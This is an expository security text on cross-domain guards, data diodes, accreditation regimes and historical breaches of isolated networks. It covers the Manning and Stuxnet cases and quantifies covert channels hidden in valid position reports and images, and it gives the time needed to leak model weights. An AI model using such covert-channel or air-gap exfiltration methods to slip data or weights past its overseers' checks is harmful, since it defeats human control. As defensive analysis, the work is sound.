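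The machine that opens the original file has no connection to the protected network. An attacker who takes it over still has to attack the machine that builds the new file, which is harder because building a PDF from a description is much simpler than parsing an untrusted one.

Another design uses software to simplify the data and a separate hardware chip to check the result. Tutin, writing for the vendor Glasswall, traces this "transform and verify" approach to guidance from Britain's NCSC on importing data. The chip is a field-programmable gate array, whose circuits an engineer can configure to run a fixed set of checks. It does not need to run an ordinary operating system, so an attacker has far less to exploit. Complex data can be hard to process in hardware alone, so the software simplifies it first. The NCSC is phasing out its original patterns for import and export and will replace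 them over time, according to Digital Watch.

Both designs protect the receiving network better than they protect secrets. An attacker who takes over the software that simplifies incoming radar data can forge tracks, but can send only what the simple format allows unless the verifier also has a flaw. On the downward path, the same software has access to the secrets, so an attacker who takes it over can write them into a valid description, which an independent verifier will pass.

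### What NIST asks of guards

NIST collects many of these measures under a control called AC-4, Information Flow Enforcement. The control has a general requirement and 32 numbered enhancements, two of which NIST has withdrawn. Most of the others concern cross-domain equipment, and NIST notes that ordinary commercial products generally lack the capabilities they describe. The following table groups the main ones by purpose:

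| Purpose | Enhancements | What NIST asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Establish who is communicating | 17 | identify and authenticate the source and the destination |
| Identify the data | 4, 5, 12 | keep encrypted data from bypassing the checks, limit embedding, and do not rely on a file's name alone |
| Divide it up | 13 | split the data into parts to which separate rules can apply, such as attachments |
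| Check it | 8, 14, 15, 19 | restrict structure and content, look for malicious or unreleasable material, and filter metadata too |
| Change it | 23, 24, 25 | mask or remove what may not leave, and regenerate the data from a standard internal form |
| Arrange the filters | 27–30, 32 | use independent filters in sequence, confirm that each has run, and keep the software that moves data between them simple |
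| Involve people | 9 | require human review under conditions that the organisation sets |
| Handle the outcome | 26, 31 | log what each filter did, and do not transfer content that failed |
| Separate the flows | 7, 21 | enforce one-way flow in hardware, and keep different flows apart |

The filters run in sequence so that every item has to pass all of them. If they ran in parallel, a routing error could let an item skip one. NIST also calls for each type of data to go through at least two filters that use different code, for example two JPEG filters built on different vendors' software. If each filter misses one malicious image in a hundred, and their mistakes are unrelated, one in 10,000 gets past both. If both use the same faulty software, the second may catch nothing the first missed.

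A separate NIST control requires organisations to switch off feedback to senders when a message fails a protocol check. An error message can help an attacker work out the rules. On an upward link, it also travels from high to low, so it could serve as a covert channel, like the acknowledgements that the Naval Research Laboratory's pump delays.

NIST calls conversion to a standard form one of the most effective ways to stop attacks and "large classes" of data theft, and rightly doesn't claim that it stops all theft. The explanation of enhancement 25 is less helpful because it describes wiping disks and other storage media, while the enhancement itself is about cleaning data during a transfer.

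Most of AC-4's enhancements contain blanks for an organisation to fill in, such as which filters to use and what counts as unreleasable, so an organisation can have every type of filter AC-4 describes and still use bad rules. NIST updated its catalogue in August 2025 but listed no changes to AC-4. The detailed US design requirements come from the NSA's Raise the Bar programme.

### From human censors to automatic guards

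The first guards, which date from the late 1970s, relied heavily on people. Landwehr (1981) surveyed them for the US Naval Research Laboratory in *Best Available Technologies (BATs) for Computer Security*. The original, ACCAT GUARD, connected two databases at different classifications. Operators monitored requests from the lower-classified database and removed secret material from the answers before they went back.

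The software company Logicon built a related guard for the US Army's Forces Command (FORSCOM) that sat between several terminals and a central computer. One operator screened the traffic for all the terminals. To help the operator, the software used information about what users were likely to be doing to filter more accurately. The Army found the guard fast enough for a trial, although some users complained.

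NASA planned a guard for its space shuttle planning network that would need no operator. The guard would distinguish an editing command, which has a predictable response, from a database query, whose answer might contain something significant. As with the position report and the briefing, software can make the decision alone only if it can predict what an acceptable answer looks like.

Later guards automated more of the release decision. The Secure Network Server Mail Guard checked addresses against approved lists, examined labels and attachment types, and required digital signatures. Lockheed Martin developed Radiant Mercury, whose main user is the US Navy, to connect highly classified networks to less classified and unclassified ones. It has run on a version of the Solaris operating system that enforces security labels, which helps prevent its less critical software from bypassing the checks.

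The early researchers also wanted mathematical proof that their guards worked. They planned to run ACCAT GUARD on KSOS, an operating system with a small, formally specified core. Proofs about the top level of that specification seem to have succeeded, but KSOS ran poorly with the layers of software above it, and the government ended the development contract in 1980. A group at the University of Texas had more success with the Message Flow Modulator, a smaller system that filtered messages and could transform them. The group wrote it in Gypsy, a programming language with proof tools, and proved some of the modulator's properties.

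### A design with a verified core

In *vCDS* (2021), Daughety, Pendleton and colleagues build a cross-domain solution on seL4, a small operating-system core that other researchers have formally verified. The high side and the low side run as separate processes on one machine, and the core controls what each can reach. Special hardware protects the high side's memory and computations. Daughety and colleagues want a system that organisations outside the military could also use, including in the cloud.

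They criticise existing products for keeping designs and test results secret, which prevents outsiders from checking them. They also describe their architecture as the first of its kind to use a formally verified base. Landwehr's survey records earlier attempts, but most of these verified only specifications or parts of the code, so the claim is plausible if "formally verified" means comprehensively proved.

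Such a proof lets filters rely on the separation beneath them. If a parser crashes or an attacker takes it over, the core can still prevent it from reaching other parts of the system. Daughety and colleagues overstate this when they write that proven trustworthiness "cannot be broken", because a proof covers only the properties it states, under assumptions such as correctly working hardware. In their architecture the guard is also an optional component, and the proofs about seL4 do not show that the guard's rules are right. A verified core can ensure that the navy's report passes through the guard, but the guard could still release a report that it should have blocked.

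### Can a secret leave in permitted content?

A guard can let a secret out even if it passes only content that meets its rules. For example, a valid position report can carry a secret in the choice of its digits. Requiring content to be free of secrets would not solve this, because no guard can check for that. In practice, attackers can also interfere with the checks, and reviewers can approve things they do not understand.

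Attackers can interfere with a guard's checks because its parser has to process hostile data to inspect it. Bratus gives the example of Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software. The software relied on a length given in the incoming message, so it read too far into its own memory and sent back whatever it found there. A similar flaw in a guard might expose part of an earlier secret message. Checking signatures does not remove the danger, because the guard has to parse a message to find the signature.

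Bratus recommends writing a precise description of the format and using tools to generate the parser from it, so that a programmer cannot forget a check the description includes. This is practical for the position report but much harder for a word-processor file, and the description itself may be wrong. Testing alone offers less assurance. In 1981, Landwehr wrote that every known serious attempt to penetrate a particular system had succeeded. The NCSC still advises designers to assume that attackers can obtain previously unknown flaws and combine several of them.

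### What a reviewer can see

A reviewer sees a rendering of the file, which omits most of its contents. Comments may be hidden, white text may sit on a white background, and a polyglot file may look like an ordinary photograph. The Australian Signals Directorate says that people are unreliable at finding hidden content without technical help, and that they do worse when items are longer or arrive more often. It asks for a process that reveals hidden content to someone who knows the subject well enough to judge it.

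Reviewers can also stop paying attention. In a US military experiment, a message system called SIGMA prompted users to confirm any action that might move information insecurely. Landwehr reports that most users confirmed every request without thinking about it or understanding what it meant. These users were confirming their own actions, so a dedicated reviewer might do better, but even a dedicated reviewer can have too much to review carefully. One person reviewing 10,000 reports in an eight-hour shift would have less than three seconds for each.

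Human review is therefore most useful for a few items whose meaning matters, such as the two-page briefing. A knowledgeable officer can recognise that a harmless-looking sentence reveals the source, but cannot tell whether the last digit of a longitude is part of a stolen key.

### Hidden data in a valid report

Suppose an attacker controls the program at headquarters that writes the position reports, and an accomplice can read them on the low side. The guard would reject a report with an extra field or an out-of-range value, but the program can still choose among the permitted values.

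The report number can be any of 10,000 values. The last two decimal digits of the latitude can take 100 values, as can those of the longitude, and altering them moves the ship by less than 200 metres in each direction. The seconds can take 60 values. The number of combinations is

10,000 × 100 × 100 × 60 = 6 billion,

which is more than 2³², or about 4.3 billion. Each report can therefore carry 32 bits of the attacker's choosing while every field remains valid.

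If headquarters sends 25 reports a day on each of 400 ships, the 10,000 reports can carry 320,000 hidden bits, or 40 kilobytes, a day. That is about a dozen pages of plain text. A 256-bit encryption key fits in eight reports, which take little more than a minute to send at an even rate. Leaking a one-terabyte file of model weights would take about 68,000 years.

The guard has no obvious way to detect stolen data hidden in the final digits of measurements. If the attacker encrypts the data first, those digits look random, as the final digits of genuine measurements often do.

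The navy can reduce how much data an attacker can hide in the reports by changing what the guard sends on. The guard can number the reports itself, so the attacker can't use the original number to carry data. It can also round positions to a tenth of a minute of arc, roughly 185 metres of latitude, and drop the seconds from the time. The attacker might still shift the latitude, longitude and time slightly to make the last remaining digit of each even or odd, which would carry three bits per report. The navy can also limit the guard to the 20 reports a day that boarding crews need most.

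| Measures in place | Hidden bits per report | Reports per day | Hidden data per day | Reports needed for a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range checks only | 32 | 10,000 | 40,000 bytes | 8 |
| Guard also numbers the reports | 19 | 10,000 | 23,750 bytes | 14 |
| Guard also rounds positions and drops seconds | 3 | 10,000 | 3,750 bytes | 86 |
| Guard also passes at most 20 reports a day | 3 | 20 | 7.5 bytes | 86, over five days |

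These measures cut the daily leak by a factor of more than 5,000, but the crews get less precise positions, and headquarters can tell them about far fewer ships.

The table counts only data hidden inside the reports, but their order can carry information too. Twenty different reports can arrive in 20! orders, enough to encode 61 bits, which is about as much as the fields still carry in a day. The guard can prevent this by collecting the reports, sorting them by ship and sending them at a fixed time, but the positions would then be hours old. The choice of which ships to include would still carry information, and the navy cannot remove that choice without making the reports useless.

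The briefing can hide far more data. A photograph of one million pixels, with three colour values per pixel, has three million values. Changing each value by the smallest possible step is invisible to the eye and can hide 375 kilobytes, more than the unprotected position reports could carry in nine days. The guard can shrink or recompress the picture, which destroys much of the hidden data. It could also refuse pictures, but an attacker can still hide data in the choice of synonyms in the text, and rebuilding the document preserves those choices.

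The Australian Signals Directorate also concludes that there are effectively unlimited ways to hide data among valid complex data, so a cross-domain solution can only reduce how much hidden data gets out in a given time. The directorate recommends monitoring the size, number and type of transfers and acting when they exceed set limits. In 1981, Landwehr suggested that the rate of unauthorised flow out of a system was one of the few realistic measures of its security.

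As with the pump, short secrets still leak. Even at 7.5 bytes a day, an encryption key leaks within a week. The navy can protect the key better by keeping it in a separate device that encrypts and decrypts on request but never reveals the key, even to the program that writes the reports.

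## Accreditation: who approves a link and on what evidence

Accreditation is the process by which an authority tests a cross-domain device and accepts the risk of a particular installation, which must happen before the navy can send its position reports to the coastguard. It involves separate decisions about the product and the site, but vendors tend to use the word "approved" without distinguishing between them.

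An evaluation establishes whether a product meets its specification. A listing lets government bodies choose the product, and an authorization lets one site run it between two particular networks, with that site's own rules and data. The navy could buy a well-tested guard from the list and still be denied authorization to use it, perhaps because the navy plans to release free text.

Two recent American announcements show the difference between listing a device and approving its use in a particular system. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *X-ARBITOR* describes a transfer device that was added to the government's list after months of laboratory assessment. Military sites may now select it, but the listing does not authorize them to connect it. *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers* (Mohseni, 2025) reports that the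 Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the US military's shared networks, obtained permission to use Amazon's cross-domain device in one of its own services, where staff had often burned CDs by hand. The permission covers the device only in that service.

### The American rules and their legal basis

The Department of Defense's *Cross Domain (CD) Policy*, an instruction dated May 8, 2015, sets out the military's procedure. Its only revision, in August 2017, was administrative. The department now calls itself the Department of War, and its official list of such instructions, *DoW Issuances*, still included the policy in September 2026 with the same two dates.

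The instruction still assigns many duties to an office that no longer exists. According to Adam, the NSA's National Cross Domain Strategy and Management Office, which had operated since 2017, formally replaced that office in February 2019. The NSA office sets the security requirements for cross-domain devices across the US government and oversees their testing.

Until 2026, the legal basis for that work was a 1990 presidential directive, NSD-42, and the White House's *Memorandum on Improving the Cybersecurity of National Security, Department of Defense* (2022), known as NSM-8. The White House's *National Policy for the Cybersecurity of National Security Systems* (2026) rescinded both on June 12, 2026. It gives the NSA's director the same main tasks, which are to set requirements for cross-domain solutions, advise their users and test products for approval.

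The director must now set those requirements through the Committee on National Security Systems, whose members also include defense, intelligence and budget officials. The new memorandum does not name the NSA office. It also provides for "alternative technical solutions" to separate domains, so cross-domain devices might not remain the only approved method.

### Showing that the link is needed

If the navy is American, its project starts at its cross-domain support element, an office that gives advice, coordinates the approvals and keeps the records. The system's owner or a central service provider, not the support element, normally runs the device.

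The support element first considers whether the navy needs a link at all, since there may be another way to do the job. If the need is real, the Department of Defense prefers the options in roughly this order:

1. Join a central service that already moves this kind of data.
2. Add a new flow to a device that such a service hosts.
3. Share a device that another organisation already runs.
4. Install a listed device as the laboratory tested it.
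5. Modify a listed device.
6. Develop a new device.

A central service can take on another customer without fresh approval if the service's configuration and authorization stay the same. Adam estimates that a new device takes at least two to five years to build and costs millions of dollars. The navy's six-field report might well suit an existing service, but the two-page briefing with a photograph probably needs its own rules and therefore more testing.

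A technical advisory board reviews the comparison of options, and an accreditation working group chooses one. Links to the most secret intelligence networks must also follow the Director of National Intelligence's rules.

### Laboratory tests and the approved list

If the navy needs a new or substantially changed device, a certified laboratory assesses it away from any working network. The laboratory checks that the requirements are correctly defined and that the device meets them. The NSA also carries out or supervises penetration testing, in which testers try to defeat the device's security.

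Adam lists several kinds of assessment, which differ greatly in how much they test. A full assessment covers every feature, whether or not the customer intends to use it. A "delta" assessment covers only what has changed since the last test, and a "regression" assessment covers only fixes for faults found in earlier tests. A separate test covers rule sets. A laboratory that has tested the latest version of a guard may therefore have examined the whole product or only a few fixes.

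A product that passes can go on the government's baseline list. The product's backers have to show that someone will pay for its upkeep and supply updates. Products reach the list through a government sponsor, which would be an obstacle for a private AI company seeking accreditation on its own.

A second list, the sunset list, names products that are being phased out. A product may be listed because the government has found a serious security problem in it, a newer version exists, its parts are no longer supported or nobody needs it any more. Organisations that want to keep using such a product, or one that was never on the baseline list, must apply for an exception and submit a plan for replacing it.

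### The site, and the officials who sign

Assessors examine the navy's guard at headquarters, together with the network around it, because laboratory tests can't show how the navy has installed it. They check the guard's configuration and whether the protections it relies on are present. They are also the most likely to notice a cable that bypasses it. The link has to carry data during these tests, so the visit requires a temporary authorization. The navy must first deal with every high-risk fault found in the laboratory.

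The authorizing official, who answers for the headquarters system, decides whether that system may operate. A risk committee for the whole department, or the working group acting for it, then decides whether the link may carry data between the two domains. The navy cannot make that second decision alone, because an attacker who gets through its guard may reach networks that belong to others. DISA, as the network provider, also reviews the site's security before approving the connection.

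The officials see the test reports, a list of known faults with a plan for fixing them, and an assessment of the threat. They can also consider the site's record in past security inspections, which matters because even a good guard is of little use if the site never installs updates. Under the Department of Defense's policy, they weigh the operational need for each flow against the risk to every affected system.

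In an emergency, much of this process comes later. If the navy learns that a ship carrying weapons will arrive in two days, the chair of the working group can issue an interim authorization within 24 to 48 hours, and the full group considers the case afterwards.

### Keeping the authorization

An authorization to link two domains lasts at most three years, and officials review it annually. At each review, the navy must confirm that it still needs the link and that the security settings have not changed. Adam calls this annual step re-accreditation and warns agencies that they cannot "install it and forget about it". Any change to the device requires approval in advance.

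The evidence for annual renewal is weaker than the evidence for the original approval. The navy may support its renewal request with its own assessment of the guard's vulnerabilities. Outside inspectors have to visit during the first year and then at least once every three years, so a mistake in the navy's assessment could go unnoticed for some time. The working group can also exempt ships, vehicles and aircraft from some of the renewal requirements.

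The Department of Defense treats a device running without approval, or outside its approved settings, as a possible leak of secrets. Staff must report it up the chain of command immediately, and commanders decide whether to disconnect it.

### Raise the Bar

Raise the Bar is the NSA's programme of stricter requirements for cross-domain solutions. The NSA says it aims to help builders and users of these devices deal with emerging threats, and to improve security while meeting mission needs at an affordable cost. The NSA office first published the resulting standards in 2018, according to Green Hills Software's *Raise the Bar*. They apply to every cross-domain device the US government operates and to those American companies sell abroad.

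The best-known design rules go by the acronym RAIN, which vendors such as Owl Cyber Defense's *Learn About Commercial Cross Domain Solutions* also use in their own material. The checks in a device must be redundant, always invoked, independent and non-bypassable. On the navy's guard, the rules would mean the following:

| Rule | What it requires | A design that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant | more than one check guards against the same failure | a single program enforces the whole schema |
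| Always invoked | every item goes through the checks | the guard skips a filter when traffic is heavy |
| Independent | one fault cannot disable several checks | two filters use the same faulty parser |
| Non-bypassable | no path leads around the checks | a maintenance port lets a technician copy files straight across |

A designer has to make a guard's checks both "always invoked" and "non-bypassable", two requirements that are easily confused. A guard that skips a filter under load does not always run its checks, even though there is no path around them. A maintenance port that lets data around the checks makes a guard bypassable, even if the guard checks all its ordinary traffic perfectly.

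RAIN's four rules address whether the checks run and how they can fail. They make the checks harder to defeat, but someone still has to choose the right checks. A guard could satisfy all four rules and still release a position report with 32 bits hidden in its digits, because the report is valid under the navy's rules.

Raise the Bar also requires hardware to separate the domains when traffic goes to or from a high-threat network. The internet is the obvious example. In *Secure Data Sharing Over High Threat Networks*, Owl Cyber Defense, which sells diodes, also includes a coalition partner's network and any less classified network that connects to a secure American one. On this reading, the navy's unclassified radar network would count, and so would the low side of most links.

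Two-way links usually have a diode in each direction, but they still rely on the filters on the high-to-low path to keep secrets in.

The NSA office revises the requirements every year in response to new threats and newly found flaws. This is reasonable for security but awkward for manufacturers, since a company that spends five years building a device may see the requirements change five times before it finishes. Owl Cyber Defense said in *A Brief Note on Raise the Bar and One-Way Transfer* that it would keep supplying hardware diodes while it updated its other products to meet the requirements.

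Suppliers also use compliance as a selling point. BAE Systems' *Cross Domain Solutions* advertises the company's diode as the first that the NSA named as compliant. According to AFRL, X-ARBITOR's architecture is one of a limited number of design patterns that the NSA's requirements accept. This should help suppliers that already build devices that way. A supplier with a different design has to rework it or persuade the NSA that the design is as good.

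Government customers bear much of the cost, either by paying for new devices or by moving to a central service. According to Green Hills, NSM-8 required agencies in 2022 to report their progress towards Raise the Bar and any funding obstacles. Federal News Network's *Defense, intel agencies look to "raise the bar" on cybersecurity* reports that it also required defense and intelligence agencies to inventory their cross-domain solutions. The White House has since rescinded NSM-8, so the committee must decide by September 2026 which related directives to keep.

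### What a Common Criteria certificate covers

Diode vendors often advertise a different kind of approval, a certificate under the Common Criteria, which is an international standard for evaluating product security. The manufacturer writes a document called a security target, stating what the product does, which threats it counters and the assumptions made about its surroundings. A licensed laboratory then checks the product against those claims, and a national authority issues the certificate.

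The evaluation assurance level, or EAL, describes how thoroughly the laboratory checked the claims:

| Level | Official description |
|---|---|
| EAL1 | functionally tested |
| EAL2 | structurally tested |
| EAL3 | methodically tested and checked |
| EAL4 | methodically designed, tested and reviewed |
| EAL5 | semiformally designed and tested |
| EAL6 | semiformally verified design and tested |
| EAL7 | formally verified design and tested |

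At EAL7, the developer must describe the product's functions and design in mathematical notation and prove that the descriptions agree. This is feasible for a small product with a simple purpose, but it would be an enormous task for a guard that opens word-processor files.

The Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode, developed by the Dutch company Fox-IT, is certified at EAL7+. The plus sign means the evaluators also checked some requirements beyond those of EAL7. The central claim in its security target is that data can pass through the device in only one direction. The certified product is only hardware, with no software or settings that an attacker could change.

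The certificate is strong evidence for that one claim, but the claim is narrow. It does not cover the proxy computers on either side, which most buyers need to send files or email. It also depends on the owner keeping the diode physically secure and having no other connection between the two networks. These conditions apply to any diode, and the evaluators cannot check them because they have not seen the buyer's site.

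A higher evaluation level also does not make a product more suitable for a particular job. Suppose the navy has to choose between a diode at EAL7 and a guard at EAL4 for its downward link to the coastguard. The guard has been evaluated less rigorously, but only the guard can stop selected data from reaching the coastguard.

Data diodes are prominent among the few products certified at EAL7, because a device with one simple function is much easier to verify than one with hundreds. ProvenCore, a small operating-system kernel from the French company Prove & Run, also has an EAL7 certificate.

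The certificate also does not replace national approval. The international agreement on Common Criteria generally requires governments to recognise one another's certificates only up to EAL2, unless the evaluation followed a jointly agreed set of requirements. In the United States, Adam says, a cross-domain solution has to be on the NSA office's baseline before the military can deploy it. The NSA has its own technical requirements for diodes and other one-way devices.

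### Other countries and NATO

If a diode controls a one-way link between a SECRET or TOP SECRET network and public network infrastructure, the Australian Signals Directorate requires it to have completed a high assurance evaluation. High assurance evaluation is a government programme, separate from ordinary commercial certification.

The chapter on cross-domain solutions in New Zealand's GCSB manual refers readers to British, Canadian and American documents for guidance. Its ban on direct flows from SECRET to UNCLASSIFIED networks is stricter than American policy, though, since the Department of Defense gives a device between those two levels as an ordinary example. American policy forbids moving data down through several levels unless an isolated device enforces the policy for each transfer. It also suggests using different products for different steps, so that a single flaw does not open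 the whole route.

In 2023 Britain's Ministry of Defence began to replace formal accreditation, in which a project finished by obtaining an accreditor's certificate, with a policy called Secure by Design. Under this policy, the senior person responsible for a programme answers for its security risks throughout the system's life. This avoids the temptation to stop thinking about security once the certificate arrives, but it also removes someone outside the programme who could refuse approval.

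NATO's security policy still requires accreditation for every system that handles NATO classified information. Security accreditation authorities in the alliance and its member states carry it out. NATO also publishes a catalogue of security products online, where anyone can look up which diodes it lists.

These differences make accreditation status hard to compare between countries. A British defence system might have no accreditation certificate, because the Ministry of Defence no longer issues them, and still be better protected than an American system with a current authorization.

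### Does accreditation make a link secure?

Accreditation does not prove that a link is secure, for several reasons that apply even if everyone involved has followed the rules.

The installed device may differ from the one that officials approved. Suppose that six months after approval, a navy administrator adds a 200-character remarks field to the position report. The guard is still the same listed product with the same laboratory report, but the new field accepts any character on an ordinary keyboard. It can therefore carry about 1,300 bits, roughly forty times as many as an attacker could hide in the original six fields. The administrator should have asked for approval first. Until someone compares the current settings with the approved ones, the approval documents will not match the link in use.

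An approved link may also have known faults. The navy must deal with high-risk findings before approval but may leave others on a list to fix later. An authorization can also rest on an exception for an unlisted device or on the quick procedure for emergencies. Properly authorized links can therefore have quite different amounts of evidence behind them.

Most importantly, the officials accept a risk for a particular purpose. They might decide that stopping weapons shipments is worth a small chance that an intruder will leak an encryption key through the position reports. Another organisation could install the same guard with the same rules to save its staff from carrying discs. Even if the technical risk were the same, the first decision would not justify the second, because the benefit is much smaller.

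Accreditation still provides useful evidence. It shows that somebody established a need for the link, specialists attacked the product, assessors examined the site and an identifiable official took responsibility. An organisation could do all of this without accreditation, but it would have to find its own testers and resist its own wish to finish the project.

### Requirements that outsiders cannot read

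Outsiders can't easily judge how good the American evidence is. The NSA office keeps its standards and guidance on Intelink, the government's network for sharing intelligence, in separate libraries for unclassified, Secret and Top Secret material, and even the unclassified library requires a government credential. Bachicha (2022) says in *Birds of a Feather*, a Sandia presentation, that the office's website lists products that comply with Raise the Bar. The public can read the 2015 instruction, which explains who approves a link, but not the detailed requirements that a guard must meet.

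American authorities publicly give only some of their reasons for secrecy. The Department of Defense states that all cross-domain solutions process sensitive information and are subject to export controls, and it requires special procedures before anyone releases the technology or information about it to a foreign government. Adam describes the devices as a high-value target. The annual revisions are another reason for secrecy. If the NSA adds a requirement because testers have broken a device, publishing the requirement could point attackers to a flaw in thousands of older devices still in use.

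This argument is strong for test reports and recent flaws but weaker for general design rules. Vendors already print the RAIN rules in their brochures, and NIST publishes detailed filter requirements that anyone can criticise. Daughety and colleagues' objection to secret designs is strongest for these general rules.

Anyone can read the Fox-IT diode's security target and see what the evaluators checked and what they assumed. An American guard is far more complicated and has far more ways to fail, yet the public can usually learn only that it passed.

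## How isolated networks have been breached

In most publicly known breaches of isolated networks, the attackers went around the boundary equipment or relied on someone inside. Public accounts of anyone defeating a diode or a guard are much rarer. Whether such a device would have helped depends on whether the breach involved another path into the network, an authorised person taking data out, a flaw in the equipment, or an unapproved connection.

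### Removable media

In 2008, malicious software later named Agent.btz spread through both classified and unclassified US military networks. William Lynn, then deputy defense secretary, disclosed the details in 2010 and called the incident the most significant breach of US military computers ever. According to Lynn, a foreign intelligence agency put the software on a flash drive, and someone plugged the drive into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. The software then copied itself onto a network run by US Central Command.

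Agent.btz copied itself to drives that people plugged into an infected computer, and from there to other computers. Getting secrets out was harder, because the software had to receive instructions from its operators and send files back to them. On a fully isolated computer, it could do neither until someone carried a drive back to a connected one. Lynn did not say whether the attackers obtained anything. The Pentagon banned flash drives from November 2008 until February 2010.

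An upward diode as the network's only link would not have prevented this infection, because the flash drive did not pass through the link. The diode would have stopped infected machines from sending files out over that link, but so would an air gap. An approved link can still help indirectly, because staff who can move files through a guard in a few minutes have less reason to use a flash drive.

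The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where the control systems had no internet connection. It spread through removable drives and local networks until it found the Siemens equipment that controlled the centrifuges. It then changed their speed while showing the operators recordings of normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that it may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges.

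How Stuxnet first got in is still uncertain. Early infections appeared at several Iranian companies, so a contractor may have carried it in unknowingly. Journalists reported in 2019 that an insider, an engineer recruited by Dutch intelligence, had helped.

An upward diode would not have stopped Stuxnet, which did not have to send anything back to do its damage. If the infected files had arrived over such a link, the diode would have delivered them. An outward diode, like the one at the OPAL reactor, blocks that route, but it protects the plant only if the plant also keeps out removable drives and visitors' laptops. A guard would have had difficulty screening for Stuxnet because it could hide in the project files that engineers use to program Siemens equipment, and engineers have legitimate reasons to bring those in.

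GoldenJackal, an espionage group, used flash drives to communicate in both directions. ESET, a Slovak security company, described its tools in 2024. The group had attacked a South Asian country's embassy in Belarus in 2019 and a government organisation in a European Union country between 2022 and 2024. Its tools for the embassy worked roughly like this:

1. The attackers took over a computer that was connected to the internet.
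2. When someone plugged a flash drive into that computer, the tools copied a disguised program to the drive.
3. The person carried the drive to an isolated computer and opened the program by mistake. It collected information about the computer and saved it to the drive.
4. When the drive returned to the connected computer, the tools sent the information to the attackers and fetched more programs for the next trip.

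The embassy's staff had in effect become a slow two-way network link. Other groups have used the same approach. ProjectSauron, which researchers found in 2016 after about five years undetected, hid stolen data in a part of the drive that Windows did not display.

If the embassy had banned flash drives and brought files in only through an upward diode, malicious programs might still have arrived, but the stolen files would have had no way out. A filter that accepted only documents would also have made it harder for those programs to get in. If the staff needed to take documents out, however, they would have needed a guard, and the attackers could have tried to hide data in the documents it released.

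In 2021, ESET reviewed 17 sets of tools for attacking air-gapped networks, covering about 15 years. All of them used USB drives, and ESET knew of no real attack that used radio, sound or heat instead.

A team led by Mordechai Guri at Ben-Gurion University in Israel built AirHopper, which leaks data from an isolated computer by making it emit radio signals that a mobile phone up to seven metres away can receive. It sends 13 to 60 bytes per second, so a 256-bit encryption key takes between half a second and two and a half seconds. BitWhisper, another of the team's methods, uses heat to pass up to eight bits an hour between neighbouring computers, so the same key would take at least 32 hours. Both methods require malicious software on the isolated computer and a receiver nearby. A diode doesn't protect against either, but shielding the room and keeping phones out of it does.

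### People with access

Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, had a clearance and an ordinary account on the military's Secret network. In early 2010 she copied hundreds of thousands of documents, including about 250,000 State Department cables, and gave them to WikiLeaks. She brought in rewritable discs that looked like music CDs, one labelled "Lady Gaga", and copied files onto them at her desk.

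Manning's account let her read the files she leaked without breaking any rule the network enforced. She could then copy them to a disc and carry it out of the building, which no diode or guard at the edge of the network could have stopped. If the computers had been unable to write discs, so that every export had to go through a guard, an attempt to send 250,000 cables would have been hard to miss. Even a generous daily limit on exports would have stopped most of them.

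The Defense Department responded by disabling the ability to write to removable media on most of its Secret computers. In March 2011 officials told the Senate that about 12% of the machines kept that ability for operational reasons. Units had to move data to networks that had no suitable link, but each of those machines still offered a path around every guard.

Jack Teixeira worked in computer support for the Massachusetts Air National Guard and had access to Top Secret material, which he leaked without using a disc drive. In 2022 and 2023 he shared it on Discord, an online chat service, first by typing out what he had read and later by photographing printed documents he had taken home. In November 2024 a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison. An Air Force investigation found that some of his supervisors had known he was looking at intelligence unrelated to his job and had not fully reported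 it.

No device between networks could have prevented Teixeira's leak, because the documents left on paper. Paper does limit how much one person can take. A few hundred pages of military plans can do great damage, but the same number of pages would hold a negligible part of a terabyte of model weights. Manning's method, copying files to removable media, has no comparable limit today. She used a rewritable CD, which holds about 700 megabytes, but a pocket-sized drive can now hold several terabytes.

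### Flaws in the equipment

Published flaws in boundary products have tended to be in ordinary software, such as administration pages and file parsers.

In 2014 the US government's response team for industrial control systems published an advisory about a flaw in the proxy server that Fox-IT sold with its data diode. The flaw was in the server's administration web page. If a logged-in administrator opened a malicious page, that page could make the administrator's browser send commands to the proxy. An attacker might have changed the proxy's settings and disrupted deliveries. The flaw could not have made the diode carry data backwards, and the diode's security certificate did not cover the proxy.

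Two-way products can fail more seriously. Genugate, a German firewall approved for some restricted government data, resembles a guard because it ends each session and inspects the contents. In 2021 the consultancy SEC Consult reported that anyone who could reach its administration page could log in as any user, including the most powerful administrator. The manufacturer, genua, released a fix. Sites that allowed access to the page only from a separate, protected network were much less exposed, but that protection again depends on how the owner installs the product.

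Attackers can exploit flaws in the software that inspects incoming data. Barracuda Networks sells an appliance that checks incoming email for malicious content. In May 2023 the company disclosed that, since October 2022, attackers had been exploiting a flaw in the part that screens attachments. A malicious attachment could make the appliance run the attackers' commands. Mandiant, a security company that investigated, linked the attackers to China and found that almost a third of the affected organisations were government bodies. Barracuda eventually told customers to replace affected appliances, even if they had already installed the fix.

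A guard's parser has to open untrusted files, as Barracuda's appliance did, and on the downward path it also has access to the secrets. The appliance was not a guard and did not meet the standards for one.

An attacker who takes over all of a guard's filters can send anything the link will carry, but taking over both of a diode's proxies still does not let an attacker reverse the flow of data.

### Connections that nobody approved

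In January 2003 the Slammer worm reached the Davis-Besse nuclear power plant in Ohio. The plant's firewall would have blocked it, but a contractor's separate line into the company's office network bypassed the firewall. The worm spread from the office network to the plant's network and flooded it with traffic. A display that shows operators the condition of the reactor's safety systems was unavailable for almost five hours. The reactor was already shut down, and the operators had other instruments.

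The Slammer infection is the clearest of these cases in favour of a diode. A working diode that let data flow only from the plant network to the office network would have kept the worm out of the plant, even with an insecure office network and a contractor's line that nobody had noticed, provided it was the only connection between the two networks.

Connections between control networks and office networks were common in industry. Sean McGurk, who ran the US Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity centre, told a House subcommittee in 2011 that in hundreds of assessments of private companies, assessors had never found a control network that was fully separate from the office network. On average they found 11 direct connections between the two, and in extreme cases as many as 250.

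If a network has eleven connections to the outside and its owner knows about only ten, installing a diode on each of the ten still leaves a two-way path through the eleventh. Better equipment on the known connections would not close that path, so the owner has to find it, for example by tracing cables and monitoring traffic.

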